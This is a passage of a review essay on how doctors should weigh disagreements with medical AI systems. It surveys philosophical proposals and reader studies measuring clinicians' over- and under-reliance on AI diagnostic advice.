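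The value of a second opinion depends heavily on how independent it is. Steyvers and colleagues found that two people's judgements of everyday photographs were more closely correlated than a person's and a classifier's. A hospital could make the second opinion more independent by having the second doctor examine the patient before he hears either diagnosis. Discussion may work better than a vote if one doctor can show the other what she missed.

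Hirmiz (2024) makes a related objection in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*. A system is most useful when it detects something no human doctor can see, but under the rule of disagreement, two doctors who both miss it will reject the correct diagnosis. She also objects that the rule treats a trivial disagreement the same as one on which the patient's life depends.

Her alternative is the "rule of nudge". She argues that an AI system is better than a doctor in some respects and worse in others, so when they disagree, the doctor should take seriously the possibility that the system is right, without assuming that it is. In a dangerous case, this might mean asking several experts, using explanation tools and reporting the system's answer to researchers. If the system's recommendation could do only minor, reversible harm and the doctor's own plan is unlikely to work, the doctor might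 try the recommendation. These suggestions are sensible and take account of the stakes, but the rule of nudge gives a doctor little more help than Article 14 in deciding how seriously to take a particular disagreement.

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) propose this right as a remedy for the inadequacy of risk-based regulation.

### When both agree and both are wrong

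Under the rule of disagreement, nobody has to check a diagnosis on which the doctor and the system agree. Kempt and Nagel think that without a disagreement the doctor has no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two parties can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a doctor who doesn't know the system's reasons can't tell whether it has really confirmed her diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand think this matters less in relatively simple tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer by its appearance.

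If they are right, the rule should require a second physician whether or not the system agrees. The system would then save no time, which Jongsma and Sand suggest may be a good reason to reject the rule. They would rather make systems easier to interpret and train doctors to watch for a decline in a system's accuracy.

Hirmiz answers that people reasonably ask for more justification when someone contradicts them than when someone agrees. She adds that agreement can be useful even if the reasons differ. If she and her partner both prefer the red velvet wedding cake, they should order it, even if she likes its sweetness and he likes its texture. The analogy is poor because a shared preference for a cake can't be incorrect, as a shared diagnosis can. But her point still holds for diagnosis. In the invented record, the clinician and the system agree about 850 patients and are both right about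 800 of them. The clinician is right 85% of the time overall and 94% of the time when the system agrees, so its agreement should make her more confident even if she doesn't know why it agrees.

The clinician and the system both misdiagnose the remaining 50 patients. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls such an error a "false confirmation". He asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with a system's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. They made 330 diagnoses. False confirmations accounted for over two-thirds of all errors, and the physicians appeared to trust the system blindly when it agreed with them. Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 diagnoses by 109 clinicians in a melanoma study and again found a large proportion of false confirmations.

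Eleven physicians are a small sample, and the two-thirds figure doesn't show how risky any particular agreement is. Agreements are common, so they can account for many of the errors even if few of them are wrong. If the clinician in the invented record follows the system in every disagreement, half of her remaining 100 errors are false confirmations, although only about 6% of the agreements are wrong.

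*AI and XAI second opinion*, an article by Rosenbacke and three colleagues, argues that Kempt and Nagel's dispute with Jongsma and Sand depends on how common false confirmations are and how much harm they do. In the invented record, the hospital would need second opinions on 850 agreed cases to look for the 50 false confirmations, or 17 for each mistake, and the second doctor would miss some of them. That might be worthwhile for a cancer that is curable only if found early, but hardly for a mild rash. Rosenbacke and colleagues would similarly match the amount of checking to the risk to patients and the accuracy of the system. A hospital could also check a random sample of agreed cases to learn how often the shared diagnosis is wrong and for which patients.

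### Leaving the disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues test the other approaches on an invented emergency. A 75-year-old patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small blood clot in a small artery of the lungs (a pulmonary embolism). The hospital uses PE-TER, a fictional AI system that performs about as well as clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots from growing. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, recommends close monitoring without drugs.

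Either treating or not treating could harm the patient. Up to 30% of patients with an untreated acute embolism die, but clots this small may not always need treatment. Anticoagulants can cause major bleeding, and the patient is worried about taking them again after bad experiences. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that Parker shouldn't simply defer, because PE-TER may have none of the information the patient has given her. If she overrules it, she loses a chance to reconsider. Asking a colleague takes time that the patient may not have, and the colleague might recommend a third treatment. They suggest she could instead prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which gives PE-TER's advice some weight without following it entirely.

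Parker should be wary of choosing a short course because it lies between the two recommendations, just as the diners in the restaurant should be wary of settling on $44. A short course may be a good choice for other reasons, but it might expose the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection against the clot.

According to Pozzi and colleagues, the approaches they criticise share four assumptions:

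- Clinicians should always resolve a disagreement with a system.
- They should do so by deciding who has epistemic authority.
- Agreement between clinician and system is unproblematic.
- A clinician and a system that disagree are opponents.

Jongsma and Sand, who wrote the article with Pozzi, had already challenged the assumption about agreement. The objection to treating the doctor and the system as opponents is also good, because if they rely on different signs, each may have detected something the other missed. *When clinical judgment and AI predictions point in different directions*, Columbia University's announcement of a talk, similarly describes such disagreements as inevitable and revealing.

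The criticism about authority is weaker. Pozzi and colleagues use Keren's definition, on which an authority's word replaces other evidence. That is a problem for full deference, but a legal power to override a system doesn't imply that the clinician's word should replace the evidence. Kempt and Nagel ask two doctors to discuss the evidence with each other. Parker can leave the disagreement about which treatment is better unresolved, but the patient will still either get the drug tonight or not.

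The article adds a way of sorting disagreements by their source. Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, since she can see how much the patient is suffering and PE-TER may have little more than the scan. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, as when both have information about the earlier bleeding but only one treats it as a serious risk. Or they may differ over values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's protects the patient from the clot and Parker's from bleeding.

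The source of the disagreement affects what Parker should do next. If PE-TER lacks evidence, she can supply it or allow for its absence. If they differ over which risk is worse, more data may not help, and she should ask the patient. The case also includes a disagreement that she should simply resolve. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with other stable and generally healthy patients, who did best on a full dose. A patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding doesn't belong in that group. If PE-TER did this, the comparison was a mistake, and Parker has a good reason to discount the recommendation.

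### A diagnosis with one right answer

Parker and PE-TER agree about the diagnosis but disagree about the treatment. Pozzi and colleagues chose such a case because they think the focus on diagnosis has oversimplified the debate. The dermatologist and her program disagree about what the lesion is, so only part of the article's view applies to their case.

Like Parker, the dermatologist should ask what information she has that the program lacks. The advice about differences in weighing carries over less well. Two people can reasonably accept different risks of bleeding, but if the dermatologist and the program have the same evidence and give melanoma probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, at least one estimate doesn't fit the evidence. Whether the lesion is a melanoma is a factual question that a biopsy can usually settle, although values do affect whether to do one.

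Pozzi and colleagues point out that illness is often a matter of degree. Cancers have stages and grades, and a doctor can revise her view of the grade without giving up her diagnosis. But seborrhoeic keratosis and melanoma are different conditions, so a disagreement about which one a patient has is not about degree. Pozzi and colleagues are right that the doctor and the AI can both be wrong, since the lesion might be a third condition. A patient with two possible illnesses may also have both.

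Sometimes an apparent disagreement about diagnosis is about how much risk to take. Suppose a doctor and a system both estimate that a patient has a 5% chance of a heart attack. The developers have set the system to recommend admission above 2%, while the doctor admits patients only above 10%. The system therefore recommends admission, and the doctor wants to send the patient home. If the system displays only its recommendation, she may waste time looking for a mistake in its diagnosis.

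In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a disputed diagnosis. A 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from a severe heart condition or from a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The doctor suspects the less urgent problem and recommends outpatient follow-up. The system gives a high probability of a cardiac event, and its output recommends immediate admission and further tests. Pozzi and Jongsma ask how doctors should tell which disagreements they need to resolve, and leave the question open. In this case, it seems clear that the doctor should resolve the disagreement before sending the patient home, because a missed heart condition could be fatal and tests can help detect it.

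### Deciding without a protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the sources of disagreement vary too much. This is a good argument against a single protocol for every condition, but not against a protocol for one system and one kind of patient, such as a rule that patients with chest pain must have heart tests before going home if the system has reported a high cardiac risk. Emergency departments rely on protocols partly because their staff have little time to deliberate.

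They object that a second opinion could delay treatment, but their own proposals could too. The responses they recommend include reconsidering one's belief, gathering more evidence, repeating the diagnostic process and referring the patient to another specialist. Most of these take longer than phoning a colleague for a second opinion.

A doctor who has no protocol and only a few minutes can start by comparing the two possible mistakes. Admitting the 68-year-old for what turns out to be a stomach problem takes up a hospital bed and causes some worry, while sending the patient home with a heart condition may be fatal. She should therefore admit the patient and order the tests, even if she still thinks the heart is fine. She can ask a colleague while she waits for the results.

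The comparison doesn't settle the embolism case, because the patient could die from the clot or from bleeding. Parker should first check whether PE-TER took the kidney disease and the earlier bleeding into account, because an omission may be enough to explain its recommendation. She can call a colleague if one is available. She should also consider which plan is easier to change. Starting with monitoring lets her give the drug later if the patient gets worse, although a second clot might not leave her enough time.

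If the choice is still close, the patient's preference should decide it. Pozzi and colleagues say that Parker has a duty to tell the patient about the embolism, but Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether patients should hear about the disagreement itself. In this case the patient should hear about it, because following PE-TER would protect against one danger and following Parker would protect against another, and the patient has already said which is more frightening.

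## Experiments on how clinicians respond to advice that contradicts them

A rule for handling disagreements works only if clinicians can apply it. A doctor who means to give a system's diagnosis its due weight may still dismiss it too quickly, or abandon her own correct diagnosis to follow it. Researchers study this mainly through reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without a system's advice. Because the researchers know the correct diagnoses, they can count how often clinicians follow the system when it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

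*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often users agree with a system doesn't show whether they were right to begin with or how its advice affected them. A radiologist who agrees with a system 90% of the time might have reached the same diagnoses alone. To find out, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the advice, or what similar radiologists think without it.

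### Physicians and language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Some of CORA's answers were wrong, although the researchers hadn't planted any errors.

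The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the original answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians therefore under-relied and over-relied on CORA at almost the same rate, in a little over a third of each group of cases. But under-reliance led to 61 wrong answers and over-reliance to only 17, because CORA was right in most of these disagreements. The physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had always adopted its answer.

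The figure for over-reliance comes from only 48 decisions, so the true rate at which physicians keep a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. That rate also seemed to depend heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. Nobody answered the questions twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. The questions came from exams and question banks, which leave out most of what a doctor learns from a patient.

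Other researchers plant errors so that they have enough to study. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unchanged for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

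Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only three of the six cases had errors in the advice. If those errors did not affect diagnoses in the other three, the 14-point difference in correct diagnoses across all six cases implies a difference of about 29 points in the three with errors.

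The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated output. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The physicians with error-free advice presumably scored higher than they would have alone, so a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error could still have scored below them. The difference therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw ratings of the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

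Physicians who can consult an unaltered model often don't use its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected correct advice, but others may have asked the model poor questions and never received correct advice.

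A later trial had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. A physician can therefore follow Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which requires her to make her own diagnosis first, and still benefit from the advice. However, physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

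### Matching diagnoses that aren't due to the advice

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers chose for their difficulty. The physicians could see an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in the rest it ran in the background without showing them anything.

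When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. So most of the matches would probably have occurred without any advice, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. Physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which at least one was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

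*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' diagnoses matched its wrong answer in 93 of those 120 (78%). In only 12 of the 93 did the pathologist go from a correct diagnosis without the AI to a wrong one with it. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the 78% figure overstates over-reliance.

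This problem affects studies that don't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left its errors in. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases. When the wrong diagnosis came first in a list of five, they gave it in 63% to 80%. These figures are only rough measures of how often radiologists followed GPT-4's advice, because some would have made the same mistakes alone and GPT-4 wasn't wrong on exactly the same cases in both formats.

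### How far clinicians moved in earlier studies

Before language models, researchers had already measured how far people shift toward advice. Psychologists use a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, is then given an estimate of 30%, and settles on 20%, her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she deferred fully. In the averaging formula used earlier, the weight of advice equals 1 − w, the weight on the system's opinion. The first study to report the measure found values mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for advice from other people.

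Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, also expected general practitioners to discount advice. They gave 157 of them descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease, then saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could revise their own. On average, the doctors' first estimates differed from QCancer's by 16.5 percentage points, and they moved 10.2 points toward it. The mean weight of advice was 0.54.

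On average, the doctors gave QCancer's estimates about the same weight as their own, but they rarely averaged the two in a particular case. They ignored QCancer in 29.0% of responses, fully adopted its figure in 27.2%, and ended near the midpoint in only 12%. The further QCancer's estimate was from their own, the more they changed theirs, although not quite in proportion to the gap. In an earlier study, by contrast, experienced general practitioners said they ignored the calculator's advice when it conflicted with their own judgement.

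Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight to give QCancer's advice would have been close to 1. That is plausible for their experiment, because the descriptions contained only facts that QCancer uses, so the doctors had no extra information. A doctor who has known a patient for years might reasonably give it less weight. Because the patients were invented, nobody can say whether QCancer's advice was right in any one case. The disagreements were also about the size of a risk. If a doctor estimates 20% and QCancer gives 4%, the patient probably doesn't have cancer by either estimate.

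In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz compared radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark, the probability a radiologist should have reached by correctly combining her own information with the AI's prediction. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also didn't allow for the overlap between the two, so they counted shared evidence twice. Extra information about the patient improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't reliably do so. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, each case should usually go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, as CoDoC does.

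### Telling good advice from bad

A clinician gains most from a system by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Two other studies recorded enough data to show how well clinicians do this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists each classified 100 photographs as melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with a classifier's answer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. The table compares the results of both studies with those of Chanda and colleagues.

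| Participants | Kept a wrong answer when the system was right | Gave up a right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 46 physicians, dermatology questions | 36% (61 of 171) | 35% (17 of 48) |
| 12 dermatologists, photographs of moles | 54% | 39% |
| 22 endoscopists, videos of the gullet | 64% (154 of 240) | 29% (20 of 70) |

The physicians answering questions were much more likely to change their answer when CORA was right (64%) than when it was wrong (35%). The difference was only seven points for the dermatologists (46% when the classifier was right and 39% when it was wrong) and for the endoscopists (36% and 29%), and the dermatologists' difference could easily be chance. When these specialists disagreed with the AI, they had little ability to tell from a photograph or video which of them was right.

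In all three studies, when the system and a participant disagreed and one of them was right, it was the system about three quarters of the time. The participants would therefore have done better by always following it. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6% with the classifier's help, but the classifier alone scored 81.9%. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, but the AI was right in 85% of the same assessments. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

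These studies are good evidence that clinicians shift substantially toward a system's answer when both have only the same image. They are weaker evidence about what happens in a clinic, because the clinicians had no chance to learn anything from the patient that might lead them to override the system.

### Planted errors and unusual cases

Tests with many planted errors make reliance on AI look more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The researchers made up a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20%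 to 46% of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 clinicians, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Seeing a classifier's probabilities for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The researchers then altered the probabilities shown to 155 participants so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest wherever the classifier had been right. A typical gain in accuracy of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and participants at every level of experience did worse.

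These experiments measure how easily wrong advice misleads clinicians, but they don't show that following it was unreasonable. A radiologist who recognised that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, and knew nothing else about the product, could reasonably expect it to be right about 11 times in 12. That figure comes from Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a rate from a run of successes. Some of her later mistakes would then result from relying on the system's record. A hospital should still worry about such mistakes, because a real system can also work well for months and then fail on a new scanner or a new group of patients.

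Whether a habit of following advice does harm overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted correct advice 64% of the time and gave up right answers 35% of the time. Physicians who switch at these rates gain more correct answers than they lose as long as the system is right in more than about 35% of the disagreements in which one party is right. Systems that hospitals have tested carefully should easily exceed that threshold. The lung pathology AI was wrong in about 2% of observations, and following it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times in more than 5,000.

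An experiment's mix of patients also affects how well its results apply to practice. Half of the photographs in the 2020 study of 12 dermatologists showed melanomas, and the researchers told the dermatologists so. The classifier flagged 84.7% of the melanomas and cleared 79.1% of the harmless moles. Its warnings were therefore right about 80% of the time, but they would be right only about 31% of the time if one in ten photographs showed a melanoma. A dermatologist who learned during the experiment how much to trust the warnings would trust them far too much in a clinic with that lower rate.

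### When the clinician is already confident

Most of these results concern disagreement in general. The main findings of Chanda and colleagues and of the ChatGPT trials combine results from physicians who were sure of their answers and physicians who were guessing. Four of the studies include some information about the clinician's confidence, and some of those also show the system's confidence.

Pálfi and colleagues asked doctors for the narrowest range that they were almost certain contained their estimate. Doctors who gave narrower ranges moved their estimates less toward QCancer's. That is reasonable if the surer doctors were also more accurate, but the study can't show whether they were.

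Tschandl and colleagues took faster answers as a sign of greater confidence. When the classifier's leading diagnosis contradicted an expert's, experts changed their diagnosis in 29.8% of cases if they were confident and 53.9% if they weren't. Using the classifier raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points among experts who weren't confident, but produced no measurable gain among confident experts (a change of −0.7 points, with a plausible range of −6.8 to +5.4). They conclude that confident experts should ignore the classifier or not use it at all.

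The evidence doesn't support that advice for cases where the expert and the classifier are both confident and disagree. The estimate covers all the cases in which experts were confident, and in many of these the classifier presumably agreed with them and so added nothing. Confident experts did sometimes switch when it disagreed, so their good and bad switches must have roughly cancelled out. The classifier might have been no better than they were in those cases, or they might have followed it in the wrong ones. Only 15 of the 302 participants had more than ten years' experience, and people can answer quickly out of carelessness as well as confidence.

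The 12 dermatologists in the study rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the classifier displayed its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the average confidence of each when they disagreed, with the dermatologists' ratings converted to percentages.

| | Dermatologists' confidence before advice | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right, dermatologist wrong | 60.8% | 65.4% |
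| Dermatologist right, classifier wrong | 63.2% | 32.9% |

The dermatologists were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, while the classifier was only about half as confident when it was wrong. If these averages hold for individual cases, the classifier was usually right when both were confident, and the dermatologists should have shifted strongly toward its diagnosis. They did this to some extent, as the classifier's average confidence was 63.3% in the disagreements where they switched and 53.7% where they didn't. After a disagreement, their average confidence fell from 61.7% to 44.3%, including in cases where they had been right.

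That pattern may not hold for other dermatologists. In the prospective melanoma study discussed earlier, dermatologists' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, and at the highest level they did better than the algorithm, so their confidence was a better reason to resist a system. The classifier's percentages are also not probabilities of being right, since they averaged 65.0% while it was correct on 81.9% of the photographs.

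Roser and colleagues asked endoscopists to rate their confidence from 0 to 9. Those who switched from a wrong answer to a right one had an average initial confidence of 3.4, and those who switched from a right answer to a wrong one had an average of 2.8. So the advice mostly changed the minds of endoscopists who were unsure. None of the four studies reports how often clinicians switched when they and the system were both highly confident, or how often those switches were right.

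### Novices and experts

Grote and Berens's reason for deferring, which was strongest for novices, depended on how the developers had trained the system. A simpler reason, which applies however the developers trained the system, is that novices are more likely than experts to be wrong when they disagree with it. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the system is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the clinician's. The system is then right in about 86% of its disagreements with a novice who is right 60% of the time, but in only about 61% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 85% of the time. The novice should therefore shift much further toward the system's diagnosis than the expert should.

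Novices gain more from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In the skin lesion experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced participants benefited most. They changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts, and tended to accept the classifier's answer even when they had been confident of their own.

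The same readiness to switch makes novices easier to mislead. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a wrong grade for a mammogram, 19.8% of the inexperienced radiologists' grades were correct, compared with 45.5% of the very experienced radiologists' grades. When the suggested grade was correct, the two groups did about equally well, at 79.7% and 82.3%. Experience offered some protection against wrong advice, but the very experienced radiologists still misgraded more than half of those mammograms.

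This protection may come with a tendency to reject good advice. Among the endoscopists, when the AI was right and their own first answer was wrong, non-experts corrected their mistake in 38% of cases (70 of 183) and experts in 28% (16 of 57). When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, non-experts gave up the correct answer in 29% of cases and experts in 28%. The experts in this study were therefore less likely to accept good advice but no better at resisting bad advice, though there were only four of them, so the pattern may not be general.

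Students may not be able to tell whether advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who hadn't yet begun clinical training. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy didn't change said it had, so feeling influenced was a poor guide to whether their answers had improved. Students would need to learn the correct diagnosis to find out, and a supervisor could make sure they do.

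## What information about the system would change the judgement

A supervisor can tell a student afterwards whether an AI's advice was right, but the dermatologist has to decide before anyone knows. She needs another way to judge how much weight to give the program's 0.9 for melanoma. She could ask how often the program is right, or how it arrived at this answer. Philosophers disagree about which of these a doctor needs to know.

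### Trusting a system without understanding it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can have good grounds for believing an opaque system's results without understanding how it works. Their view, computational reliabilism, requires only that the results come from a process that is trustworthy most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can reasonably believe that a dose is right because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

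Evidence of reliability has to come from outside the program. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds: tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that a result isn't a quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts. They add that reliability can vary between hospitals. IBM's Watson for cancer care, for example, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

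London, who compares opaque systems to poorly understood drugs, reaches a similar conclusion. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, he thinks good clinical studies justify using either one by showing that it helps a specific group of patients under specific conditions.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trust. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a diagnosis, comes from a second program as opaque as the first. A doctor who finds the map convincing still has no proof that it shows what the first program did. But researchers can test a heat map, for example by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If a good record justifies believing a diagnosis, it should justify believing an explanation too. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as a further sign of reliability, and in one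 place they call it necessary, although they say elsewhere that their account doesn't require it.

A reliable result may not settle what to do. Suppose a program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the result and believe they are putting safety first.

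Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, agree that a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, but reply that the two kinds of justification are not always easy to separate in medicine. IDx-DR, a retinal screening program that reports only whether to refer a patient, is an example. The result "refer" combines a finding about the patient's eyes with the developers' choice about how many cases of eye disease to miss in order to avoid needless referrals. A doctor who believes the result because the program is reliable also accepts that choice.

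The title of Grote's commentary from the same year states its demand: *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*. A system that is usually right may still be confidently wrong about an image unlike any in its training set. The dermatologist can't tell from a good record whether the man's lesion is such a case, but could learn this from a warning by the system.

For melanoma, there is also less evidence of AI's reliability than computational reliabilism would require. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a review from the German Cancer Research Center, found only 11 suitable studies that assessed patients' lesions as they came in. On average, AI systems caught 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists caught 78.6%, and both correctly ruled out melanoma in about 75% of the other lesions.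 But the plausible range for the 80.9% figure runs from 63.6% to 94.5%, and at the low end AI would miss more than a third of melanomas.

Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, partly because doctors had preselected lesions they suspected were melanoma. The dermatologist doesn't suspect the man's lesion, so studies like these may have little bearing on cases like his.

### Which facts should move the dermatologist

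More specific facts may help the clinician, but each matters only if it changes how much more often the program would report melanoma when the growth is a melanoma than when it is harmless.

The program's diagnosis of melanoma should generally raise the clinician's confidence that the lesion is melanoma more if the training labels came from biopsies than if they came from dermatologists' opinions. A diagnosis from a program trained on opinions still suggests that her colleagues would disagree with her, but the program may share their mistakes.

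But doctors rarely biopsy a growth they recognise at once as harmless, so a training set of biopsied lesions may contain few ordinary seborrhoeic keratoses. The program could be excellent on suspicious moles and poor on the kind of growth she thinks this is. She should therefore ask which lesions the developers collected as well as who labelled them.

She should also ask how often the program is right when it reports a confidence of 0.9, and move less towards its diagnosis if the answer is 70% than if it is 90%. Developers can measure this for an image classifier. A language model's stated confidence may be almost useless. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 308 multiple-choice questions about patients in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. In one of their experiments, stated confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 for wrong answers and 92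 for right ones. A doctor should ignore such a number and go by how often the model is right on similar questions.

Clinicians may need to weigh a system's positive and negative diagnoses differently, depending on its accuracy on realistic cases. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* compared three AI models with 652 doctors on 100 cases. According to McNulty (2026), the AI had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 in separating malignant from benign lesions and correctly identified 94% to 97% of the benign ones, which implies that it caught only about 67% to 70% of the cancers.

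An alarm from such a program multiplies the odds of cancer by at least 11, while an all-clear divides them by only about 3. If the dermatologist's evidence is independent of the program's, an alarm should raise her estimate of the probability of cancer from 0.1 to above 0.5, while an all-clear should lower it from 0.9 to only about 0.75.

The man's skin colour matters for the same reason. According to *CAMEO* (2026), models trained mostly on lighter skin miss early disease in darker-skinned patients. If the man has dark skin, the dermatologist should therefore be especially wary when the program finds no disease. A warning may keep most of its value, unless the program also gives more false alarms in patients like him.

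The dermatologist needs the program's sensitivity and specificity for patients with the man's skin tone, which published fairness scores may not include. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) describes attempts to improve SkinGPT-4, a model trained mostly on images of lighter skin. One of the paper's measures is demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a diagnosis in different groups, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

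Information that the program lacked can raise or lower the clinician's estimate of the chance of melanoma. Melanoma is less likely than the program's report suggests if the lesion hasn't changed in twenty years, and more likely if the lesion has doubled in size since spring. If the missing information has no bearing on the diagnosis, she has no reason to discount the report.

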